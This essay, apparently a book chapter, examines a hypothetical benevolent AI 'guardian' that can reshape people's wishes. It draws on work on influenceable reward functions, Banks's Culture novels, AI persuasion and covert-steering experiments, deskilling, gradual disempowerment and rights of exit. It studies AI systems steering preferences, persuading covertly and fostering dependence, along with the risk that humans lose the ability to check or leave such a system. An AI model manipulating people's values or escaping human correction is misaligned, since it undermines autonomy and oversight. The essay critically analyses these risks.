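If a guardian can change what the sailor wants, someone has to decide whether it should follow her past, present or future wishes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) express this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, the world changes, and a fixed rule scores the result. In their version, the person's state of mind can also change, sometimes because of what the agent does, and the scoring rule changes with it. Telling the agent to get the highest score is no longer enough, because someone must first decide which state of mind's scoring rule to use.

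In one simple example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob at first rates seeing them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates seeing more of them at +100.

The same numbers apply to the sailor. Each year the guardian either leaves her alone, which scores zero, or steers her towards a life on land. While she still longs for the sea, she rates a year of steering at −100. After one year she no longer longs for it, and she rates each further year of steering at +100 because she is glad of her garden and job.

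Suppose the guardian steers her for *n* years. The total is −100*n* if every year is scored by her earlier wishes, and +100*n* if every year is scored by her later ones. If each year is scored by the wishes she has at the time, the first counts as −100 and each of the others as +100, so the total is 100(*n* − 2).

| Years of steering | By her earlier wishes | By her wishes at the time | By her later wishes |
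|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | +800 | +1,000 |

A guardian that goes by her earlier wishes never steers her, and one that goes by her later wishes steers her even if it plans only a year ahead. A guardian that goes by her wishes at the time leaves her alone if it plans one year ahead, but steers her if it plans three years ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for permanent changes. If the person's average satisfaction after the change can be higher than it could ever be without it, an agent that adds up satisfaction at the time will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. A guardian that plans for whole lifetimes is more likely to meet that condition.

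Limiting an AI to short-term planning does not solve the problem either. An AI that considers only the next click will serve clickbait, which pleases people for a moment and leaves them disillusioned.

Most people will feel that the sailor's earlier wishes should take priority. But suppose the same table describes a man addicted to heroin, whom the guardian steers away from the drug. He hates the first year and is grateful for all the others. His later wishes seem to have the better claim, although the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may be unable to identify the right answer, which depends on whether the person changed in a legitimate way. The guardian's benevolence doesn't settle this, because what the sailor wants from it while she longs for the sea differs from what she wants once she has her garden.

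Always following a person's earlier wishes also causes problems. If the guardian begins with a woman who is already happy on land, it has to keep her there and steer her back if she starts to think about boats. Following a person's first wishes can even make them miserable. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition coaxes him into writing poetry and keeps him at it long after he has come to hate it.

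"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible aims for an AI and finds fault with all of them. One aim is to serve a single privileged set of wishes, as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition does, but somebody has to choose that set. The most cautious aim allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of the person that could result would prefer this to the AI's doing nothing. This would stop a guardian from taking away a sailor's longing for the sea, because the version of her who still has that longing would object. It would also stop the guardian from helping an addict, and in many cases it permits only doing nothing. It is also hard to say what doing nothing would mean for a guardian that has been part of the sailor's world since she was born, because nobody knows who she would have become without it.

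These toy examples prove that each aim can go wrong, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count. But a friend who helps someone change has only a little influence, and other friends may encourage the opposite change.

Later work has mostly tried to say which changes an AI should respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes of mind, such as those that come from considering relevant information, from changes that an AI might rightly ignore. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that an AI can satisfy people's expressed preferences either by respecting their agency or by shaping what they come to want, and that measuring satisfaction cannot show which it has done. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations rather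 than a single user, and cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran that alignment should mean "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences".

The number of people a guardian steers also affects whether anyone questions the change. If it steers one woman away from the sea, her old friends remember what she used to talk about and may ask what happened. Nobody is left to ask if the guardian has steered her friends and everyone else in the same way.

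### The Culture as a managed population

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, a 2025 essay that deliberately reads Banks's novels against their obvious meaning, claims that something like this has happened in them. It first points to how alike the Culture's citizens are. There are trillions of them, from several humanoid species, yet nearly all have the same mild values. Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games*, is considered odd because he is competitive and takes little interest in other people, traits that are ordinary on Earth. There seem to be no sociopaths, so the Culture has to recruit an outsider when it needs one. Nobody raises an army of clones, although the Culture's limitless resources would allow anyone to do so.

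The essay concludes that the Minds control what their citizens are like, possibly through very subtle propaganda but more likely through genetic changes. It describes the humans as closer to pets than to independent agents, trapped in a "sugar bowl" without realising it.

The Minds also designed a language, Marain, to shape the minds of the people who speak it, as Jacobs (2009) explains in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*. While visiting the Empire of Azad, Gurgeh speaks almost nothing but the local language, and a drone notices that his personality is changing. After speaking Marain again for some time, he begins to play the empire's board game in the Culture's style, with authority spread across the board instead of concentrated at the top.

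Jacobs suspects that the Minds' power depends heavily on tools such as their language and drugs. They easily manage people who use both, but are much worse at predicting anyone else. When the Minds secretly tried to reform the caste society of a species called the Chelgrians, they set off a civil war that killed billions.

The usual reply is that the Culture's people are gentle because they lack nothing, so they have little reason to rob or conquer anyone. A reader who commented on the essay adds that these people are less alike than the essay suggests. In *Look to Windward*, two groups argue for centuries about an enormous cable-car system. The dispute shows that citizens have opinions of their own, but it doesn't threaten the Minds, and the essay had already allowed for tame disagreements.

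The concert in the same novel is better evidence. Jacobs describes how anyone on the habitat could enjoy a perfect simulation of it, but people want to attend in person so badly that they reinvent money. They trade favours for tickets, inviting people they can't stand to dinner and even agreeing to go camping with them. If the Minds had designed everyone's wishes for convenience, they would probably have left out the wish to be there in person.

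The genetic changes may also be less sinister than the essay suggests. Banks once told *Wired* that people in the Culture were "just too nice", having altered their genetic inheritance to make themselves relatively sane. If people made that change themselves, the Minds did not impose it on them. Their descendants inherited a temperament that others had chosen, but people on Earth don't choose their own temperament either.

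Marain, like every language, carries assumptions, and no child chooses the language she grows up with. The drone in the novel suspects that Marain is overrated. Marain is troubling because a single group designed it and a whole civilisation thinks in it. Gurgeh can at least learn another language, live among strangers and compare the two ways of thinking. If a guardian shaped every language and school on the planet, nobody would have another way of thinking to compare with their own.

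### What the persuasion experiments found

Banks could give his fictional Minds whatever influence he liked, but two groups of researchers measured how far the AI systems of 2026 could persuade people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did.

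In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a conversation about something else. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were very bad at telling when a persuader was making things up.

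The effects also faded. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to steering. They built a chatbot and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

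The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect, though a more sensitive three-question measure showed a slight change.

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) sees the same gap more widely, with powerful effects in studies but no sign of them in the real world.

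A guardian would not face most of these obstacles. The chatbot had to wait for someone to mention money, whereas a guardian could influence where a child goes to school and whom she meets there, without arguing for anything. It would have her whole life to influence her, while the chatbot had eight weeks. The voters could have gone back to another chatbot if they disliked this one, but a guardian has no competitors. Velez and colleagues point out that they kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, so a determined company might achieve more.

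Still, the results give some reason to doubt that intelligence alone could make anyone believe anything. People forget, lose interest and change the subject, however clever the arguments are. If AI persuades mainly by supplying more information, a far more intelligent system might be less persuasive than its intelligence suggests, because people can read only so much. The "super-persuader" that Bostrom and colleagues feared remains a conjecture, and nobody can test its effect on people without building one.

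Open argument was by far the more powerful method in the comparison between open and covert persuasion, so making the guardian argue openly would not make its influence weak. Openness would still be valuable because it would give people a chance to notice the influence and answer back. Having the guardian talk at human speed might do more to limit that influence.

### Losing the ability to manage alone

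Even a guardian that never directly altered anyone's wishes would change people by helping them. In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville (1840) imagined a mild government that looked after all its citizens' needs and pleasures. Unlike a father preparing his children for adulthood, it would try to keep its citizens in childhood. It would soften their wills without breaking them, until they seldom chose for themselves.

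People can lose skills when a machine does the work for them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found growths called adenomas in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they started using AI. This was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have changed at the same time.

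In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues report an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary one did 48 per cent better in practice sessions but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had no chatbot. The harm therefore came from the kind of help, and a guardian could choose the less damaging kind.

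Judgement may suffer as well. Mill compared our mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. If the guardian always plots the course and comes to the rescue, sailors have no reason to learn which risks are worth taking. They would also become less able to object, because a sailor who has never planned a voyage can't tell whether the guardian has a good reason for closing the harbour.

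Objecting also requires some leverage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people to function. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If machines do the work instead, people lose that leverage even if no machine tries to seize power. They may lose their skills even sooner, because few people will train for years for a job they expect a machine to take.

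Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford food and shelter, from relative disempowerment, in which they remain comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. Their scenario involves many competing AI systems with nobody in charge. A benevolent guardian would make sure everyone had food, but it would not restore people's leverage, and it would remove what was left by running the farms and power stations itself.

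*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a fair criticism of forecasts, but it matters less here, where the guardian is assumed to exist already.

### Handing over decisions

Some people already let chatbots run parts of their lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. They define an AI as disempowering someone if it leads her to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not authentically hers, or act against her own values. They could seldom see what a user's values were, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

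The most common serious problem, a severe potential for distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in only 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment. Some users asked for complete romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, then sent them word for word. Some of them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". One group asked whether to shower or eat first, and other users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

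Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of the AI distorting a user's value judgements. They warn against concluding much from this, because their method relied on users complaining within the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted without her noticing would have no complaint to make, just as the steered woman has none about her garden.

People also seem to like this kind of help, since users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A guardian that gave people whatever they approved of might therefore make them more dependent. To keep them independent, it would sometimes have to tell a man to decide for himself whether to eat or shower first. This doesn't override any choice, though it sounds paternalistic because the guardian is denying him the answer he wants for his own good. He can still do either,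 and any friend might have answered him the same way.

### When reliance becomes subjection

Relying on others is normal and often makes people freer. Patients depend on doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, and hardly anyone could build a telephone or purify water. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and they don't count a sailor as disempowered just because she uses GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars. She might want to keep a sextant aboard in case the electronics fail, but she still decides where she ought to go. They also think deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to do it.

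Their view of doctors is more guarded. A doctor controls which medicines a patient can get and much of what she understands about her own body, so the relationship could always disempower her. Whether it does depends on whether the doctor acts in her best interests as the patient sees them. Medical training and ethics exist partly to make doctors likely to do so.

Patients are protected partly by their doctors' ethics and partly by other doctors who can check their work. A patient can get a second opinion, and if a treatment goes badly, a court can call experts who have never met the doctor. A villager with only one doctor within a hundred miles has less protection than a patient in a city, even if the village doctor is better than the city patient's doctor.

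Reliance becomes subjection when neither the person nor anyone independent who would act for her could recognise that the help had gone wrong and stop it. A small child whose parents have cut her off from all other adults is very close to this point, while someone who uses GPS is far from it. People under a guardian can't stop its help, because nobody can defeat it, but they may keep or lose the ability to recognise its mistakes. If some of them still plan voyages, set bones and grow food, they can notice when the guardian does these things badly and tell it so, and a guardian that wants to do well by them has reason to listen. If nobody can still do these things, even its honest mistakes will go unnoticed.

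A guardian could keep people capable by teaching them to do things it could do better itself. But human surgeons would then lose patients whom the guardian could have saved, and those patients might reasonably object to dying for the sake of everyone else's independence. Surgeons could avoid most of these deaths by practicing on simulated patients. The ability to run a whole economy would be harder to preserve, because people can't fully practice it in a simulation. If they lost that ability, they would have to accept the guardian's help on whatever terms it offered.

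## What a right to leave protects

People who can leave a guardian do not have to accept its help on whatever terms it offers. Suppose the guardian has set aside islands where it never intervenes, and anyone may move there. A sailor who found its supervision unbearable could settle there and sail wherever she liked.

Leaving would free a person from an arrangement she disliked. The chance to leave might also help people who never use it, because a ruler has a reason to treat people well if they can go elsewhere. If people could leave easily, staying would be some evidence that they were willing. It was not evidence of this for Hume's man aboard the ship, because he could not easily leave.

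An exit can do one of these things without the others. A prisoner who secretly tunnels out ends his own imprisonment, but his escape gives the governor no reason to treat the other prisoners better, and the fact that they remain doesn't show that they want to be there.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of how leaving disciplines people in power. He argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the managers of a failing organisation can learn that something is wrong when members leave and revenue falls, which he called exit, or when members stay and complain, which he called voice. Taylor notes in *Exit Left* (2017) that Hirschman thought exit could weaken voice or strengthen it.

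Leaving makes complaints less effective when the people who care most go first. If a state school gets worse, the most demanding parents may move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. But the option to leave can also make complaints harder to ignore. A husband is more likely to listen to his wife if he knows that she could divorce him and manage well on her own. Taylor concludes that making exit cheaper may at first harm the most vulnerable people, because only the better-off can afford to leave, and then help them once everyone can afford to.

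The powerful must also lose something when people leave. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in 1961 because it was losing so many people of working age. When Hungary let East Germans cross into Austria in 1989, the exodus deprived East Germany of workers and strengthened the protesters who stayed, since only reform would stop more people from leaving. Taylor finds a similar effect when Black Americans left the South during the Great Migration. Some of the most oppressive southern cities and states cracked down on lynching and improved schooling to keep their cheap labour.

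These governments needed workers, but the guardian could lose ten million people without running short of anything. It cares about them, so it would be sorry to see them go and might ask itself what it had done wrong. But it would be responding to their unhappiness, which it could have discovered by listening to them. Human managers learn from departures partly because people often complain about things they would sacrifice nothing to escape, so leaving shows that a complaint is serious. The guardian probably already knows which complaints are serious.

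Exit could weaken the people who stay. The first to leave would probably be people who dislike being looked after and can still manage alone, and they are also the people best able to notice the guardian's mistakes. The guardian would then hear fewer complaints without having improved. It could reduce this loss of criticism by letting people who had left visit and argue.

### The case for relying on exit

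The political theorist Chandran Kukathas treats the right to leave as people's main protection against the groups they belong to. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* pictures a liberal society as a sea and the associations within it as islands (Norton, 2021, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*). Each island's members make and enforce their own rules, however illiberal, and anyone who will not comply leaves or faces exclusion. This arrangement is valuable even to people who do not care about freedom, because they can live by their beliefs alongside others who share them. On Kukathas's view, a community could hand its whole life over to a guardian, as long as nobody stopped its members from leaving.

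Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, develops the idea through a thought experiment. You imagine a world and the people in it. Each of them may stay or leave for any world they can imagine, and everyone in that new world has the same right. He calls a world that all its rational inhabitants may leave an association, and a world that confines some of them an "east-berlin". Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out that leaving a world or creating a new one takes no effort or resources in this model.

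Nobody could remain a tyrant in such a model. If you made yourself an absolute monarch, your subjects would all move to an otherwise identical world without you. People would likewise keep a guardian only if they were better off with it than in the same world without one.

Nozick noticed that the creator could get around the right to leave by imagining people who want nothing more than to live in his world, "even though in it they are abject slaves". Nozick therefore forbids the creator to design people with such wishes, or to give them a past that the creator knows will cause them. He allows influences whose effects the creator does not foresee, because the creator cannot exploit those effects.

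That exception covers most of what human parents and governments do, but it is little use to a guardian that can foresee how many sailors a school will produce. If the guardian knows that a particular upbringing will make people want to stay with the guardian, arranging that upbringing breaks Nozick's rule, even if the guardian chose the school for its excellent teachers. To satisfy the rule, the guardian would have to leave much of children's education to people who cannot predict the results.

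Taylor defends exit for republican reasons. He takes the example of the drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet. He supposes that many people offer to look after keys and that the drinker can drop anyone who serves him badly. The drinker would then hardly need to give instructions, because keyholders would have to do as he wished or lose him to a competitor. Pettit himself accepts that people who can set an arrangement aside at will have "a certain sort of control" over it. The guardian, however powerful, might therefore not dominate those who stayed if they could really leave whenever they liked.

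Taylor extends this reasoning to marriages, jobs and towns. He borrows an idealised model from the economist Charles Tiebout, in which people know what every town offers and can move at no cost. In this model, a town whose officials took bribes or harassed residents would soon be empty. Economists have found some signs that real towns compete for residents. In New Jersey, for example, house prices rose where towns spent more of their local taxes on schools. But these studies mostly concern ordinary public services, and a town has much less power over homebuyers than a guardian would have over people in its care. Taylor accepts that exit offers the least protection against national governments, because emigrating is too difficult and expensive for most people.

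Pettit doubts that a state could give everyone a right to leave its authority, because this would put the state "at the mercy of individual whim". Taylor replies that federations survive even though they let people move freely between their parts. A right to leave would threaten the guardian even less, since it does not need anyone's taxes or obedience to keep operating.

Real alternatives might also make a guardian's rule legitimate. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)* (2004) describes the philosopher Michael Otsuka's argument that if people chose a hierarchical society despite having viable alternatives, respecting their choice would require others to accept that society as legitimate. If he is right, people with somewhere good to go could choose to live under a guardian, as others choose to enter a monastery.

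### Who is able to leave

For Kukathas, a person is free to leave a group as long as nobody physically restrains her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* points out that, on this view, a woman who is tormented by her husband, has no money and is terrified of the outside world is still free to leave him. Taylor calls the exit rights in Kukathas's and Nozick's theories "entirely formal", and notes that Kukathas would let groups raise their children illiterate.

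In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Susan Moller Okin objected that a right to leave is least useful to the people who need it most, especially girls and women in religious and cultural groups. Suppose a girl's parents take her out of school at twelve and arrange her marriage at seventeen. By the time she is old enough to leave, she may have two children, no qualifications and a lifelong belief that outsiders are wicked. The upbringing she would need to escape may also have made her want to stay.

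Even in an open society, people with the same right to leave use it at very different rates. Americans are free to move between states, and Taylor reports that about half of college graduates leave the state where they were born by age thirty, compared with 27 per cent of people who finished only high school and 17 per cent of high school dropouts. Some of those who stay are surely happy where they are, but Taylor attributes much of the difference to the cost of moving, a lack of information and the need to live near relatives who can help in hard times.

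Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's aim of protecting people's consciences, but argue that people also need the capability to leave. Kukathas's defenders can reply that somebody has to supply the schooling and money this requires, and that whoever does so gains power over every community. This worry is serious under a guardian, which would be the obvious supplier. But the guardian already has that power, so withholding the schooling and money would make people less able to leave without making them any safer from the guardian.

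Okin also doubted that exit should be the main remedy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a devout Catholic woman who wants a larger role in her Church wants to be heard within it rather than to leave. The sailor might love her town and its hospital, and object only to one locked harbour. If the guardian answers every complaint by offering her a house on a remote island, she can escape the lock only by giving up everything else.

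### What a real exit needs

If the sailor decides to move to the islands, they must be somewhere people can live. An iceberg would not do, even if the guardian never went near it. She must also be able to afford the move. If the only boat to the islands costs everything she owns, the price could stop her from leaving almost as effectively as if the guardian had closed the harbour.

The sailor has to know what life on the islands is like, and she should be able to hear about it from the people who live there as well as from the guardian. The political theorist William Galston, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that a person must be able to assess the alternatives, be free from brainwashing and be fit to take part in another way of life. To meet the last condition, the sailor needs enough practical skill to live on the islands.

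A right to leave requires that nobody follow the person who leaves and continue to run her life. This condition needs an exception for people who leave in order to harm others, since a kidnapper cannot escape the law by crossing a border. But if the guardian followed her merely because it feared for her safety, she would still be under its control.

She also needs a way back, because she cannot be sure what the islands are like until she has lived there. This might be the easiest condition for a friendly guardian to meet. Human communities often shun people who leave, partly to discourage others from following, but a guardian that wishes everyone well has no reason to.

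Families make leaving harder. The sailor has no dependants, but another woman might have a son whose medicine is available only under the guardian. She is not free to go unless he can still get it. Children born on either side have not chosen to live there, so someone has to prepare them to choose. In 1972, the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Some critics argue that this leaves children unready for citizenship, and others that it rules out too many of the lives they could lead. Nozick thinks that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but admits that parents might not want theirs to hear about a community "of great sexual freedom" a hundred miles away.

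Finally, someone other than the guardian has to guarantee the exit. A wife's right to divorce protects her because a court can grant the divorce when her husband objects. It would protect her much less if she needed his permission, even if he had promised to give it. Nozick's scheme for real communities relies on a central authority to enforce each person's right to leave, but he says he has "nothing special to add" about how to control that authority. The usual methods for controlling human governments depend on people being able to stop the authority when it breaks the rules. The guardian could meet all the other conditions if it tried, but it cannot be its own independent guarantor.

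### When life outside is worth 5

Suppose a woman values a year of life under the guardian at 100 and a year outside at 5. If moving is no burden, she has reason to leave only if the value of a year inside falls below 5. The guardian could take away almost 95 per cent of what makes her life good, and she would still be better off staying.

More generally, leaving makes sense only if life inside is worth less than life outside minus the burden of leaving. The table spreads that burden evenly over her remaining years.

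| Life outside, per year | Cost of leaving, per year | She leaves if life inside falls below | Loss from 100 that she would put up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 80 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

A person under a benevolent guardian may never need the protection of a right to leave, because the guardian will not set out to make her life worse. But her choice to stay can also be evidence that the guardian treats her well, and that evidence is stronger when life outside is better. If life outside is worth 5, she would stay whether life inside were worth 100 or 6. If life outside is worth 80, she would stay only if life inside were worth more than that, so her staying is better evidence of good treatment.

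The evidence is much weaker if the guardian also controls what life outside is worth. Suppose life on the islands is worth 80, and the guardian introduces rules that reduce the value of life under its care from 100 to 60. She would leave. But if the guardian also stops sending medicine to the islands, and life there falls to 50, she stays. She is 40 worse off than before, yet the guardian has not forced her to do anything and nobody has left. The guardian might even have good intentions. It could decide that the medicine would save more lives elsewhere, or that comfortable islands tempt people to leave when they would be safer at home.

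The value of life outside can also fall even if nothing on the islands changes. If a woman loses the skills she would need there, a life once worth 60 to her may now be worth 5. The guardian could cause the same drop by steering her until she no longer cared for that kind of life.

Generosity increases the gap too. If the guardian raises life inside from 100 to 1,000 and life outside stays at 5, she would now put up with a loss of up to 995 rather than leave. This alone does not wrong her, just as an excellent hospital does not wrong its neighbours by making them reluctant to move away. But the guardian may be responsible for how poor life outside is. Suppose people lived reasonably well on their own land, at 60, until the guardian took over the land and machinery. It should then at least make sure that people who leave can live as well as they could have if it had never existed.

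Being able to return makes leaving much less risky. Suppose the woman has 40 years left, and life on the islands will turn out to be worth either 130 a year or 5, compared with 100 if she stays. She can find out which only by living there for a year. If she could never return, moving would be worthwhile on average only if the chance of a good outcome were above 76 per cent. If she can return after a bad first year, a chance of just over 7 per cent is enough, because she would lose only 95 in total if the move went badly and gain 1,200 (30 a year for 40 years) if it went well.

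### How people leave the Culture

Banks lets discontented people leave the Culture for a civilisation that suits them better. His galaxy has dozens of major civilisations and hundreds of minor ones, so they have far more choice than people on a planet with a single guardian. But they lose access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, supervises their arrival to keep them from starting with too great an advantage over the people already living there, and it may interfere later if it sees fit.

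Under these rules, people give up a lot by leaving. Someone who has never had to worry about illness or money might have to start again in a society with crude medicine and hard work. If she compares the two lives and stays, it may only be because she doesn't want to lose good doctors.

The rules do protect the people she would join, because one person with the Culture's technology might be able to conquer a less advanced planet. Banks imagines a megalomaniac who acquires a starship with no AI to run it and sets off to become a god or emperor on such a planet. He may fly wherever he likes, but Contact may follow him and prevent him from harming anyone he meets. Mill would not object to that. The right to leave the Culture does not include a right to rule other people.

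It is harder to justify taking a food-making machine from a hermit who wants to live on an empty moon, because she has no neighbours to conquer. Contact also has very broad discretion, since it can interfere as it thinks appropriate. Misfit AIs face similar limits. They can accept a redesign, take a smaller role in the Culture or go into an exile as constrained as the humans'.

The Peace faction left on much better terms. Just before the Culture went to war with the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority that voted against war declared itself neutral and split from the majority. After the war, many members preferred to stay outside as long as the majority refused to renounce the future use of force. The faction still has millions of ships, hundreds of huge artificial habitats called Orbitals and whole star systems.

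Members of the Peace faction took their homes and technology with them and could rejoin later. Banks argues that breakaway groups are harder to control in space than on a planet, because ships and habitats can supply themselves and move away, while an army can surround an enclave on the ground. The faction's ships also had Minds, so the group depended much less on the majority's permission than a single person who leaves with nothing.

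The change was smaller for the humans aboard, who left the Culture's majority but still lived on ships run by Minds. A passenger who disagreed with her ship's vote could look for another ship, but that ship would have a Mind too. Gillis (2008), in *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism*, complains that people throughout the Culture and its offshoots depend entirely on the Minds for anything complicated, and finds it odd that so few go off on their own. The Peace faction shows how a group can secede when it has superintelligences on its side, but its example is much less helpful to people who want to live without any superintelligence.

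### Leaving the guardian's services and leaving its reach

The sailor could stop using the guardian's services and still be under its power. On the islands, she might do without its forecasts, its hospital and its rescues. If it also stopped watching her, she would have the solitude she wanted. She would have to plan her own voyages, and nobody would steer her towards gardening.

These are large gains, but the guardian could still cross the water and lock her new harbour. In Kukathas's image, the guardian is more like the sea than any of the islands. People can move between islands, but if the guardian's power covers the whole planet, they cannot move beyond its reach. Even Subliming, the departure from the material universe that Banks describes, would not help the sailor, because she only wants to go sailing.

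People already live with something like this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anyone who leaves one state ends up under another. But emigrants do change rulers, and their old government usually cannot follow them. If there were several guardians and none could overpower the others, a sailor could likewise escape one by moving to another, though she would still live under a guardian. The guardians would not need to compete for her as towns compete for taxpayers. They might also agree to treat everyone the same way, so that moving between them changed nothing.

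### A protected life without AI

A scheme posted online in 2025 would let everyone choose between two paths. On one, people would have enhanced, much longer lives in partnership with a powerful AI. On the other, they would keep their natural biology and lifespan and have little to do with AI, though it would still supply their food, housing, energy and medical care and protect them from threats to human survival. People on the natural path could join the enhanced one at any time, even at the end of their lives. People on the enhanced path could also switch, but they could not completely undo their enhancements.

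This would greatly reduce what people lose by leaving. With good food and medicine, the traditional life might be worth 80 to the woman in the example instead of 5, and she would have a way back. But although she would see less of the AI, she would still depend on it for many of the things that made that life worth 80.

The AI could still override people to prevent irreversible harm. Drowning is irreversible, so a literal reading of that exception would let the AI stop the sailor on either path. A narrower version suggested in the scheme would cover only threats to humanity's existence and require several parties to authorise any override. Under that version she could sail, provided the AI obeyed the rule.

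One person's departure from the traditional path can make life worse for those who remain. Suppose ten households live in a traditional village. One wants to leave in any case. Another will stay only if all ten do, another only if at least nine do, and so on. After the first household goes, the others follow one by one, although nine of the ten would have preferred to stay in the original village. They may each have chosen freely, but the empty village does not show that they disliked traditional life. This is a problem for the scheme's answer to the objection that everyone might eventually abandon the traditional path, which is that their leaving would simply show what they preferred. A guardian that wanted to preserve the choice might have to help small communities keep their schools and boatbuilders even when few people used them.

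The AI maintains the traditional path and could close it, so people who take that path may seem to have only a permission to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses distinctions from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to explain what such a freedom can include. A person has a permission to leave if she has no duty to stay. She has a claim if others have a duty not to stop her, and an immunity if nobody has the power to take away her permission or claim.

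The sailor could have a moral claim to leave even if the guardian didn't recognise it, just as an innocent prisoner has a right to go free even if nobody will open his cell. If the guardian has no authority to cancel her claim, she also has a moral immunity. But the guardian could still physically stop her, and no one could make it let her go. A right of exit that people can count on has to include some protection against being stopped in this way. Pettit and Kramer would disagree about whether the guardian's settled goodwill is enough protection, just as they disagree about the open harbour.

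Permission to leave does more to show that people consent than to protect them from domination. If the islands are pleasant, people know what life there is like, and the guardian reliably lets them go, then those who stay are probably willing to live with its help. But by staying they have not agreed to its power to override them, because it would still have that power if they moved to the islands.

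The guardian's permission to leave would matter most when it was sure that leaving was a mistake. Suppose a man with diabetes wants to move to an island that has no insulin. If the guardian warns him, offers him a supply to take and lets him go even if he refuses it, the guardian treats the decision as his. If it keeps him at home to save his life, people can leave only when the guardian agrees they should.

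## Becoming the guardian's equal: enhancement and Subliming

A sailor who moves to the islands is still less powerful than the guardian, which could follow her there. She would be safer if she became its equal, so that it could no longer overrule her at will, or if she went somewhere it could not reach. Banks's stories include versions of both. Some people in the Culture have their personalities copied into AIs, and whole civilisations leave the material universe by Subliming.

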